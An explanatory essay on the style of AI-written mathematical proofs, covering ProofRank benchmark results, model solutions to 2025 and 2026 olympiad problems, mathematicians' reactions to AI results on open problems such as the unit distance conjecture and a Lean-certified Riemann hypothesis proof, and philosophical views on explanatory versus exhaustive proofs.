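A classical theorem shows the difference. If *AB* is the diameter of a circle and *C* is another point on the circle, the angle at *C* is a right angle. In the traditional proof, the radius from the centre *O* to *C* splits the triangle into two isosceles triangles, *AOC* and *BOC*, so the angle at *C* equals the sum of the angles at *A* and *B*. The three angles add up to 180°, so the angle at *C* is half of that, or 90°.

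With coordinates, one puts *A* at (−1, 0), *B* at (1, 0) and *C* at (*x*, *y*). The lines *AC* and *BC* are perpendicular if this expression is zero:

```
(x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = x² + y² − 1
```

It is zero, because *C* lies on the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1.

The first proof depends on thinking of the extra line. The second only requires translating the problem into algebra, without a picture or inspiration, which suits a system that works in text. The same expression is negative when *C* is inside the circle and positive when it is outside, so the calculation also shows that the angle is obtuse for points inside and acute for points outside. On harder problems the algebra can run to pages, and a reader may learn much less from it.

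People use coordinates too, and the 24% is hard to interpret without knowing how often one person's solution would match no one else's. If a problem has three collected human solutions, each using a different method, none of them matches the other two. Leaving out one human solution at a time would give a human rate to compare with the models' rate, but Petrov and colleagues don't report one. They warn that their set of human solutions is incomplete and that an unmatched solution is not new mathematics. The 31% is also uncertain, because more attempts per model would presumably match more of the human methods.

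The grouping is fairly stable. When GPT-OSS-120B sorted smaller subsets of the solutions, the results matched its original grouping on about 88% of pairs.

### Asking for a different style

A model may be able to write in styles other than its usual one. Petrov and colleagues reran 11 of the models with an added instruction and compared the results with the original ratings.

| Instruction | Median change in the targeted rating | Median change in accuracy (points) | Largest drop for any model |
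|---|---|---|---|
| Make it easier to follow | +66 | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Make it harder | −262 | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Use less computation | +250 | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| Use more computation | −181 | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Be brief (mild) | +634 | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Be brief (strong) | +1114 | −10.9 | −31.7 |

Asking models to be very brief lowered their scores the most, because they left out difficult steps or asserted them without proof, and the solutions then failed the completeness check. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 31.7 points. It was the most accurate model and already one of the most concise, so it had little padding to remove. It may still have been able to solve the problems, since a right answer with a missing step also counts as a failure.

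The results for computation show more directly whether models calculate because they have to. GPT-5.4's rating for computational ease rose by 319 points and GLM-5's by 411 when the models were asked to compute less, and neither lost any accuracy. Heavy calculation therefore seems to be at least partly a habit for these models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.9 points of accuracy under the same instruction, so some models may need the calculations more. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than 11 points under all six instructions, including those that asked for opposite things, so the added text may have hurt it regardless of content.

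Instructions affected all the models, but their ranking changed little except when they were asked for harder proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still the wordiest when every model was told to be brief.

Asking for several methods in a single response raised the average number of distinct methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39, so the models can produce more methods than they normally do. It also lowered accuracy by a median of 11 points.

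### How far to trust the judge

Almost every number in ProofRank depends on a language model's output. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) calls the lack of a reliable automatic evaluator a key bottleneck, since expert grading is accurate but slow and expensive. Petrov and colleagues checked their correctness filter on 200 solutions and found that it was right on 93.5% of them. In ten of its 13 errors, the filter accepted a solution with a missing step.

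Three of the authors and one outsider with olympiad experience compared the style of pairs of solutions by hand. Identical choices counted as 100% agreement, opposite choices as 0%, and a preference for one solution paired with a tie as 50%.

| | Agreement between people | Agreement of the automatic measure with people |
|---|---|---|
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
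| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |

The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, does about as well as a second person on the first two measures. On conciseness, people barely agree with one another, because solutions are wordy in different ways. The ratio of 3.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore a sound measure of how much a program can cut, but a weaker guide to what a reader would find tedious. GPT-OSS-120B is also one of the 13 models it rates, but it gave itself low ratings, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The outside rater compared only 22 pairs on each measure, too few to check the authors' own judgement precisely.

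The annotators also judged which solution was more insightful and which was more elegant, and agreed on both more than 80% of the time. ProofRank doesn't rate the models on either quality. In one example, the problem is to find how many rooks fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. A rook meets this condition only if it is first or last in its row or its column.

Step-3.5-Flash's solution uses the 8,096 border cells. If an interior rook is the first in its row from one end, the border cell at that end must be empty, and the same holds for the other three directions. No two interior rooks can be matched to the same empty cell. There are therefore at least as many empty border cells as interior rooks, so the total can't exceed 8,096. Filling the border with rooks gives exactly 8,096.

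Gemini 3 Flash instead counted the rooks at the ends of rows and the rooks at the ends of columns, subtracted the overlap, and treated the first and last occupied rows separately. Its solution was 526 words long, compared with 653 for Step's. Both annotators found Step's solution wordier but more elegant, more insightful and less computational.

Solutions that need less computation aren't always more insightful, so a rating of computational ease can't replace a judgement of insight. On a probability problem from the 2026 AIME, both annotators found GPT-5.4's solution more computational than Qwen3.5's and also more insightful. Across all the pairs, computational ease correlated moderately with elegance (0.51).

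### Problem 1 of the 2025 olympiad

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Their solutions are public. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared them with human solutions problem by problem and found the greatest difference on the easiest problem.

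Problem 1 concerns a triangle of points (*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *a* + *b* is at most *n* + 1. Exactly *n* lines cover all the points. A line is *sunny* if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every *n* ≥ 3.

The usual human solution reduces the problem to *n* = 3 by removing one side of the triangle at a time. The triangle's boundary contains 3(*n* − 1) points, and a line that is not a side meets at most two of them. If none of the *n* lines were a side, they would cover at most 2*n* boundary points, which is too few when *n* is at least 4. So one of the lines is a side, and removing it along with its points leaves a triangle one size smaller with the same number of sunny lines.

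There, examples exist for 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines, and a short check of cases rules out 2. The one line that isn't sunny may be a side, the line next to a side, or the line through a corner:

- If it is a side, three points remain, and any two of them lie on a line parallel to a side. A sunny line can cover only one of the three, so two sunny lines are not enough.
- Otherwise, the parallel side still has all three of its points. A sunny line meets that side at most once, so again two are not enough.

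Google's model proved a more general lemma, which deals with all the non-sunny lines at once. In outline, suppose at least one line is sunny and *v* of the lines are vertical. Let column *c* be the first column with no vertical line on it. It contains *n* + 1 − *c* points, and each of the *n* − *v* non-vertical lines covers at most one of them. So *n* + 1 − *c* is at most *n* − *v*, which means *c* is at least *v* + 1. But each of the *c* − 1 columns before it has a vertical line on it, so *c* is also at most *v* + 1. The vertical lines are therefore exactly the first *v* columns.

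The same argument works in the other two directions. The non-sunny lines must fill the triangle from its sides inwards, leaving a smaller triangle of size *k* that the *k* sunny lines have to cover. For *k* = 2, that triangle has three points, no two of which lie on a sunny line, so *k* = 2 is impossible. Counting the edge points rules out *k* ≥ 4.

Epoch AI notes that this proof uses paragraphs of algebra to delete a side, a step that Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, handles in one sentence. It suggests that models lack the spatial intuition to see that a similar triangle remains, and so have to reach the same conclusion with symbols. That may explain the model's approach, but the lemma also proves more than Chen's sentence does. It fixes the position of every non-sunny line and removes the need for the separate *n* = 3 cases in Chen's solution.

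Epoch AI describes OpenAI's solution as logically similar to Google's, though some other readers thought it was closer to the usual human approach. Nearly everyone found its prose striking.

### Clipped prose and familiar arguments

OpenAI's solutions leave out articles, verbs and sometimes whole clauses. One example is a step in the solution to Problem 3, which concerns functions *f* on the positive whole numbers such that *f*(*a*) always divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*). Earlier steps establish that either *f*(*n*) = *n* for all *n*, or *f*(*r*) = 1 for every odd prime *r*. The purpose of this step is to show that, in the second case, no odd prime divides any value of *f*.

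Suppose an odd prime *r* divides *f*(*n*). Setting *a* = *n* and *b* = *r* in the condition shows that *f*(*n*) divides *rⁿ* − 1, so *r* does too. But *r* divides *rⁿ*, so it can't divide *rⁿ* − 1. OpenAI's model ended this argument with "difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot."

The reasoning is what a person would write. According to Epoch AI, the solutions to Problem 3 from both companies follow the same steps as Chen's, with small variations. Its assessment of the whole paper is similar (the difficulty ratings are Chen's, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is what he calls brutal):

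| Problem | Difficulty | For people | The models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight solves it | Long algebraic argument |
| 2 | 20 | A grind in geometry | The same grind |
| 3 | 25 | The obvious steps work | Same approach as people |
| 4 | 15 | Straightforward, with a fair number of cases | Same approach as people |
| 5 | 15 | The obvious steps work | Same approach as people |
| 6 | 50 | Long, needs creativity and abstraction | No correct answer |

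Casework and grinding in these solutions thus often come from the problem. Problem 4 calls for cases whoever solves it.

Google's solutions read quite differently from OpenAI's. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, an online collection of reactions, quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Colin Fraser, a reader quoted in the collection, found OpenAI's version of one proof "impenetrable" and Google's hard but possible to follow. The computer scientist Ernest Davis said that the proofs from Google and all earlier language models, whether right or wrong, were smooth enough to paste into a textbook.

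Readers commenting on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offered two explanations for this style. One was that heavy reinforcement learning produces it, since it resembles published chains of thought from other heavily trained models. The other was that habits from the chain of thought had carried over into the final text because nobody had trained them away. The explanations are compatible, and DeepSeek's experience is consistent with both. Its R1-Zero model produced reasoning that was hard to read, and the company made the successor's more readable by training it on conversational examples. Epoch AI thought the style probably didn't matter much, since the underlying logic was human-like. That may be right for a grader, but a student trying to learn from the proof would probably disagree.

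Le Duc and Liberti (2025) report in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* that two copies of the publicly available GPT-5, working together, also solved five of the six problems. One copy writes a proof and the other checks it. If the second copy points out an error, the first tries again. Once the second copy accepts a proof, the model translates it into Lean, and a person checks that the Lean theorem has the same assumptions and conclusion as the original problem.

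Le Duc and Liberti point out that under this protocol the written proof may be wrong even if Lean accepts the formal proof and the theorem is therefore true, because nobody has compared the two proofs step by step. The November 2025 version of their paper also warns at the start that the checking is unfinished and that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct. These proofs are therefore weak evidence about style, since ProofRank's results without the correctness filter show how misleading it can be to compare proofs that may be wrong.

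### Why Problem 6 resisted

Problem 6 of 2025 is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

The natural first try leaves the diagonal uncovered and tiles each row with one strip to the left of the gap and one to the right. The first and last rows need only one strip, so an *n* × *n* grid takes 2*n* − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for *n* = 2025. For grids of size 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0, 2 and 4 tiles, and nothing better exists. At size 4 the formula gives 6, but five tiles are enough (each letter is a tile and each dot an uncovered square):

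```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

On the full grid, a larger version of this pinwheel needs only 2,112 tiles, so a solver who extends the pattern from three small cases is wrong by almost a factor of two. Graders of earlier models called this habit proof by example.

The solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer than 2,112 tiles. The known proof treats the positions of the uncovered squares, taken row by row, as a sequence. Any sequence of 2,025 different numbers contains a rising and a falling subsequence whose lengths multiply to at least 2,025, so the two lengths add up to at least 90. A further argument shows that the number of tiles is at least 2,025 plus that sum minus 3, and therefore at least 2,112. Subsequences do not appear in the problem statement, and checking small cases, however many, would not prove the bound for the full grid.

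Epoch AI concludes that Problem 6 required abstraction, creativity and many steps together, while the other five required little that models hadn't already shown. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had described all AI systems as lacking creativity, citing AlphaProof's brute-force proof of the hardest 2024 problem. The 2025 exam could not test that claim properly because it had no problems between difficulty 25 and difficulty 50. OpenAI's model gave no answer to Problem 6. A Scientific American article based on an interview with two of its developers presents this as progress, since a model that recognises failure is less likely to invent a proof.

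### Full marks in 2026

A year after Problem 6 seemed to mark a limit for models, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai and scored 42 points, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that a system from Huawei also received full marks.

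Publicly available models have also caught up. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that five of them produced no completely correct solutions in a parallel test in 2025. However, Epoch AI credits one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with solving Problem 3 when given four attempts. A year later, Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* gave the 2026 problems to eight public models. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had other language models grade the proofs and kept each model's best score on each problem.

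| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| Median contestant | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

The gold medal cutoff was 29. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost points only on Problems 2, 3 and 6, the three on which the median contestant scored 0 or 1. Problem 5 was also hard for people, but not for any of these four models. So the weaker models still have trouble with roughly the same problems as people do, though the strongest no longer lose points on them.

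The 2025 findings therefore no longer describe what models can solve. It is less clear whether they still describe how models write, because Chen and Cline report scores and prices but don't discuss the arguments. ProofRank, which tested models released up to August 2026, is the best available guide to style. GPT-5.4, at least, still often used calculation in geometry. The clipped prose may not have lasted. A GPT-5.4 solution that Petrov and colleagues print is in ordinary full sentences, and GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions have very little padding and a middling rating for how easy they are to follow. However, OpenAI entered a different model in 2025, and nobody has reported giving these models the 2025 problems to compare the prose line by line.

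Cline has published the full record of its runs, including the proofs. An olympiad coach could repeat Epoch AI's exercise on these proofs. The coach could check, for instance, whether GPT-5.6 Sol solved the 2026 Problem 6 with an idea contestants would recognise or by working through cases, as AlphaProof did in 2024.

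## How mathematicians read AI proofs of open problems

Unlike an olympiad problem, an open problem has no human proof to compare with a model's, so the evidence about the model's proof comes from the specialists who read it. The best-documented case is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture by an internal OpenAI model in May 2026. Alon and eight other mathematicians rewrote the proof, and each added personal remarks.

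### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2*n* pairs. Choosing a longer distance that occurs often in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance is 1, gives more pairs. One good choice is √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Going 1 across and 8 up is a step of length √65, and so is going 4 across and 7 up. Swapping the numbers and changing signs gives 16 such steps from every point, so a large grid has nearly 8*n* pairs at this distance.

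The steps come from factoring. If the complex number *a* + *bi* stands for the point (*a*, *b*), then 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor of each gives a number at distance √65 from zero:

```
(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i
```

Two choices for 5 and two for 13 give four numbers, and rotating each by quarter turns gives 16 steps. Including the prime 17 doubles the number of steps to 32 but also lengthens them, so the grid has to grow. Each further prime makes the grid grow by a larger factor than the last. Erdős's grids therefore have about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. This grows faster than *n* but more slowly than *n*^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The best proven upper limit, a constant times *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

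OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs for a fixed ε > 0. Its construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. Among the numbers *a* + *bi*, the prime 5 splits into one pair of factors. In larger number fields, an ordinary prime can split into *f* pairs of factors, for *f* as large as one likes. There are then 2^*f* ways to choose one factor from each pair.

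Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field, and in a badly chosen field these losses would cancel the gain. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields, called a *class field tower*, in which the losses are too small to cancel it. Each number in such a field has *f* complex coordinates. The construction takes numbers whose coordinates all stay within a fixed bound and plots one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. In these fields, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number moves the plotted point exactly one unit and changes each of the other coordinates by one unit, so enough points stay within the bound.

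The number of points and the number of partners per point both grow exponentially with *f*. Suppose there were 1,000^*f* points with 2^*f* partners each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, *N* points would have about *N*^0.1 partners each, and the number of pairs would grow like *N*^1.1. Alon and colleagues work out an explicit example in which the exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess over 1 disproves the conjecture.

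### What the model wrote and what people changed

The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition, and Alon and colleagues simplified the argument.

| | Model's proof | Human version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary primes | Many, each to the first power | One, such as 101, to a high power |
| Tower of fields | Built in steps of degree 3 | Built in steps of degree 2 |
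| How the gain outweighs the losses | A careful balance between the number of primes and the growth of the fields | Raise the power until the gain is large enough |

Will Sawin thought of using a single prime after reading the model's proof. In retrospect, the nine mathematicians call the model's balancing act "unnecessarily subtle". Both versions share the central idea of fixing the primes and letting the field grow, and the human one takes only a few pages. Melanie Matchett Wood criticises the model's paper for leaving out closely related earlier work, which the human version cites.

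Neither version of the proof is a long list of cases. Arul Shankar describes the proof as very "human", though extremely ingenious. He also calls it quite well written, but people had already polished the text he was describing.

According to Shankar, the model's chain of thought moved quickly through a vast array of ideas from many areas, most of them attempts at a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. The final proof is short and built on that idea, and someone who read only the proof would not know how broad the search had been.

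### Disagreement about originality

Shankar concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas. Noga Alon calls the use of number theory elegant and clever. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, is more reserved. His surprise faded somewhat when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid in a natural, though highly non-trivial, way. He credits the model with wide technical knowledge and great patience in pursuing approaches that people might have dismissed.

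Timothy Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it instead, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He does not claim that this happened, but he guesses that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the same proof.

Wood believes that if the same experts had spent as much time looking for a counterexample a month earlier as they spent reading the model's solution, they would have found one. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, since most people believed the conjecture.

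Jacob Tsimerman's experience casts some doubt on this. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields, but only ones of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree increase, but found the prospect "very scary" and made no progress. Sawin explains why the approach that worked looked unpromising. In any single field, the natural generalisation of the grid gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing in the calculation suggests that changing the field would help. Tsimerman knew the ingredients and did not find the construction, though one person's brief attempt is not the organised effort Wood has in mind. Tsimerman also warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

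Bloom also asks whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything, and answers with a "moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory is more useful in discrete geometry than people suspected, but it introduces none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sawin tried to extend the method to two neighbouring problems, the number of distinct distances among *n* points and unit distances in three dimensions, but met serious obstacles in both because each prime contributes a much smaller gain, which the losses outweigh. So the idea can be reused in principle, but perhaps not very widely.

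These are careful remarks by leading experts, but OpenAI chose the result and approached at least some of them. For example, two OpenAI employees asked Daniel Litt to check the proof. Several of the nine experts had never worked on the problem.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

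The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, but readers saw only the successful attempts, about a tenth of the total. Only ten manuscripts came with a summary of what the model had tried. Reactions to the release are therefore almost entirely about written solutions.

Roman Sauer gave one of the most specific reactions, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335 both use his favourite technique for studying manifolds, the curved spaces of geometry, although he says the problems could hardly be further apart. The technique replaces a manifold with a related object from ergodic theory that divides into sheets and can be studied with measure theory. Both solutions also use a paper on curvature in which Sauer and Sabine Braun applied the technique, and a later paper by Hannah Alpert that extended their work. Sauer calls the solutions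 "deeply creative".

Here the model applied a published idea in settings where its inventor had not, much as it did with class field towers in the unit distance problem. This kind of insight depends on very wide reading and has little in common with checking cases.

Dana Moshkovitz had a very different experience with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had spent much of her career trying to prove. In a unique game, each variable takes one of several values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one fixes the other. The conjecture is that it is computationally hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. If it is true, it is also computationally hard to improve even slightly on a standard approximation method for many optimisation problems.

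*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes messages that Moshkovitz sent her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on the night of the release. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Proofs in this area usually encode each value as a long string, so that a test can check it by looking at a few positions. A reader needs to know how often the test accepts a correct encoding and how often it accepts a wrong one. Moshkovitz could get these figures only by asking OpenAI's Astra model, which combined claims from throughout the paper. The manuscript also relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule this out, and many of its citations were irrelevant.

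The code was new to her, a strange recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". She still suspects there is a proof that uses a more natural code, but she thought people could learn a lot from the model's version.

She complains of poor explanation and unfamiliar ideas, not brute force. A proof that invents a new code contains an idea, even if its best-qualified reader can't yet see why anyone would think of it. The Lean proof that accompanies the paper confirms the theorem without explaining how someone might arrive at the code.

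Some papers also depend on others in the release. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Earlier researchers had hoped to settle this by defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a simple type of formula. The model avoided that step, which looks like a real change of approach. But the proof uses two new results from the same release, both unconfirmed at the time, so anyone who wants to understand it has to read at least three papers.

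In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the release as a whole. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and absorbing its proof. They now call the mass release of dense, unreadable proofs "industrial pollution" because it uses up the limited attention this process depends on.

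The unit distance proof became shorter and clearer through such a process, but nine mathematicians took part. One of them, Victor Wang, suspects that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. Nine readers for each of the 372 results would mean more than 3,300 readings. DeMillo and Lipton's worry about attention is therefore plausible, but it does not show that the proofs lack ideas.

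All these reactions were quick. Proofs and Prompts asked for gut feelings. Its respondents chose to write in, and most did so within three days. Henry Wilton, who cares about at least a dozen of the problems, thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality, but he had only glanced at them and expected checking them to take months.

Johnson's Washington Post article *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes a more organised reading earlier in the year, when 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI proofs of ten research problems. Across four AI systems, seven of the problems received a passing grade. Organised grading avoids relying on volunteers' first impressions, but a passing grade is weak evidence of how much a reader learned.

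Later papers may be harder to use as evidence of how models write. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that when OpenAI announced three more results at the end of October, it had already handed them to expert "shepherds" for completion. Anyone studying the style of these proofs will need the drafts from before the experts changed them.

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

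Gowers's relief in May reflects a common belief that AI does best where it can search for a counterexample. Three refutations in July seemed to support this belief. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* recounts that on 19 July Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two more refutations later that month, of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

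Larger counts do not support the belief. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at how the top 300 were resolved. Leech and colleagues counted counterexamples in the October release. In *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 made a rougher count by searching the abstracts for words such as "counterexample".

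| Count | Results | Share that are counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| djbinder | AI results among the top 300 problems | about a fifth |
| djbinder | Human results over the past decade, same list | about a quarter |
| Leech and colleagues | OpenAI's 372 results | 21% (78) |
| 机器之心 | OpenAI's 372 results, word search | about 13% (about 50) |

The gap between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI favours proofs. Even with 100 AI results on the list, chance could easily produce a difference of five percentage points. The counts also presumably overlap, since OpenAI's release contains many famous problems. But they do rule out a strong preference for counterexamples, at least among the results of autumn 2026. In May, Gowers was already betting that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected.

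The share of counterexamples is a poor measure of how much AI relies on search. The unit distance disproof is a counterexample, yet it needed number fields of growing degree, and placing points at random would not have found it. But AlphaProof's solution to the hardest problem of the 2024 olympiad included a proof that worked through many cases. To find out how much AI relies on search, someone would have to read the arguments and classify them.

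### The Riemann hypothesis in four pages and 17 million lines

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The further right a zero lies, the more the number of primes up to *x* can differ from its predicted value.

OpenAI's October release contained a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the difference to roughly *x*^(7/8), or 10¹⁴ when *x* is 10¹⁶, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly √*x*, or 10⁸. The weaker result came with a 199-page paper and a Lean proof. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper introduces a new sieve (a method for counting primes by filtering out other numbers) and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A specialist can read the paper and judge how new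 that contribution is.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean code, with no paper. The code is about 17 million lines long.

The note is mainly an account of the discovery. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises how Alpöge began in an easier setting, then steered the work towards one in which he might be able to combine two ideas, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage, reads the note as praise for Claude and a record of the interaction between man and machine. The note gives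 readers some sense of where the proof came from, but nobody could check the theorem from it.

The archive allows exactly that check. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes how the Lean community applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days before the announcement:

- The theorem must be the right one. Alpöge used the statement already in mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had helped to put there and which experts had examined many times.
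- The code must compile in full. This takes about 100 GB of memory, and dozens of people reported success, all with identical exported proofs.
- Nothing in the code may change a definition or add an axiom. Volunteers restated the hypothesis in a fresh file that imports only mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- The result must not depend on a bug in Lean. Several independently written kernels checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 GB. One of them needed less than 28 minutes.

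The Lean community certified the proof within a day. None of these tests required anyone to follow the argument, and McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read all of the code. He quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The 17 million lines are weak evidence of an enormous search through cases, because formal proofs are generally longer than human ones. The ratio between the two lengths is called the *de Bruijn factor*. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that it is probably very large in theoretical computer science, which would mean that it varies a lot with the subject. It also depends on how much background the library already contains and on whether anyone has shortened the code. Attempts to shorten machine-written proofs have shown that they often contain removable text. Alpöge's archive also proves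 a more general statement about a family of related functions, so some of its lines are not needed for the classical hypothesis.

Nobody can calculate the factor for the Riemann proof, because there is no human version to compare it with. If a full exposition took 500 pages of 40 lines each, the factor would be 850.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a better comparison. Anthropic's Lean proof of it has about 13 million lines, nearly as many as the Riemann archive, yet the theorem has had a human proof full of ideas since the 1990s. So an archive of this size doesn't rule out a proof that rests on insight, and a very short formal proof can be pure casework, like the one-line check that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*.

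As of 25 November, the Riemann proof still had no complete human exposition, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). In a lecture that summer, the mathematician Terence Tao argued for giving more credit to the work of digesting a proof until the result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alon and colleagues did this work for the unit distance problem. Alpöge's note suggests that the Riemann archive contains at least two main ideas. Until someone extracts them, readers can't tell how much of the remaining code is background, repetition or casework.

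## Whether exhaustive search differs in kind from insight

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) imagines an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 pages of correct Lean code with no reusable idea. Alpöge's archive probably doesn't fit that description, since his note points to at least two ideas. Mathematicians would disagree about what was wrong with the imagined proof. Some would say that it lacked an explanation, which no amount of checking can supply. Others see an insight as an efficient way to handle many cases at once, so they would consider the proof only inefficient. Asvin G. thinks the answer depends on who is reasoning. People rely on ideas because they calculate slowly, and a faster reasoner might prefer more cases and fewer ideas.

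### Proofs that explain and proofs that only establish

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy compared proofs with chess problems. A good chess problem has many variations, each with its own answer, but Hardy wanted a proof to follow a single line of attack and thought the enumeration of cases one of the duller forms of argument. This is a judgement of taste and has no bearing on whether a proof is valid.

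Gian-Carlo Rota made a stronger claim in *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Proof* (1997). He accepted that a computer had verified the four-colour theorem, the statement that four colours are enough for any map. But he held that a verification may not show why a theorem is true, and that mathematicians keep looking for the reason after the theorem has been verified.

The philosopher Marc Lange discusses a small example of this difference in *Because Without Cause* (2017). On a calculator keypad, the digits 1 to 9 form a square. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in either direction, then typing them again backwards, gives a six-digit number such as 123321. There are 16 such numbers, and all are multiples of 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but doesn't show whether it is a coincidence.

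Another proof starts from the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they are *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then

```
111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d)
```

and 1221 is 33 × 37. This argument covers all 16 numbers and shows which feature of the keypad matters. It also predicts that 135531 is a multiple of 37, although 1, 3 and 5 are not in line on the keypad. For Lange, the second proof explains the result because it traces what the 16 numbers have in common to a single source.

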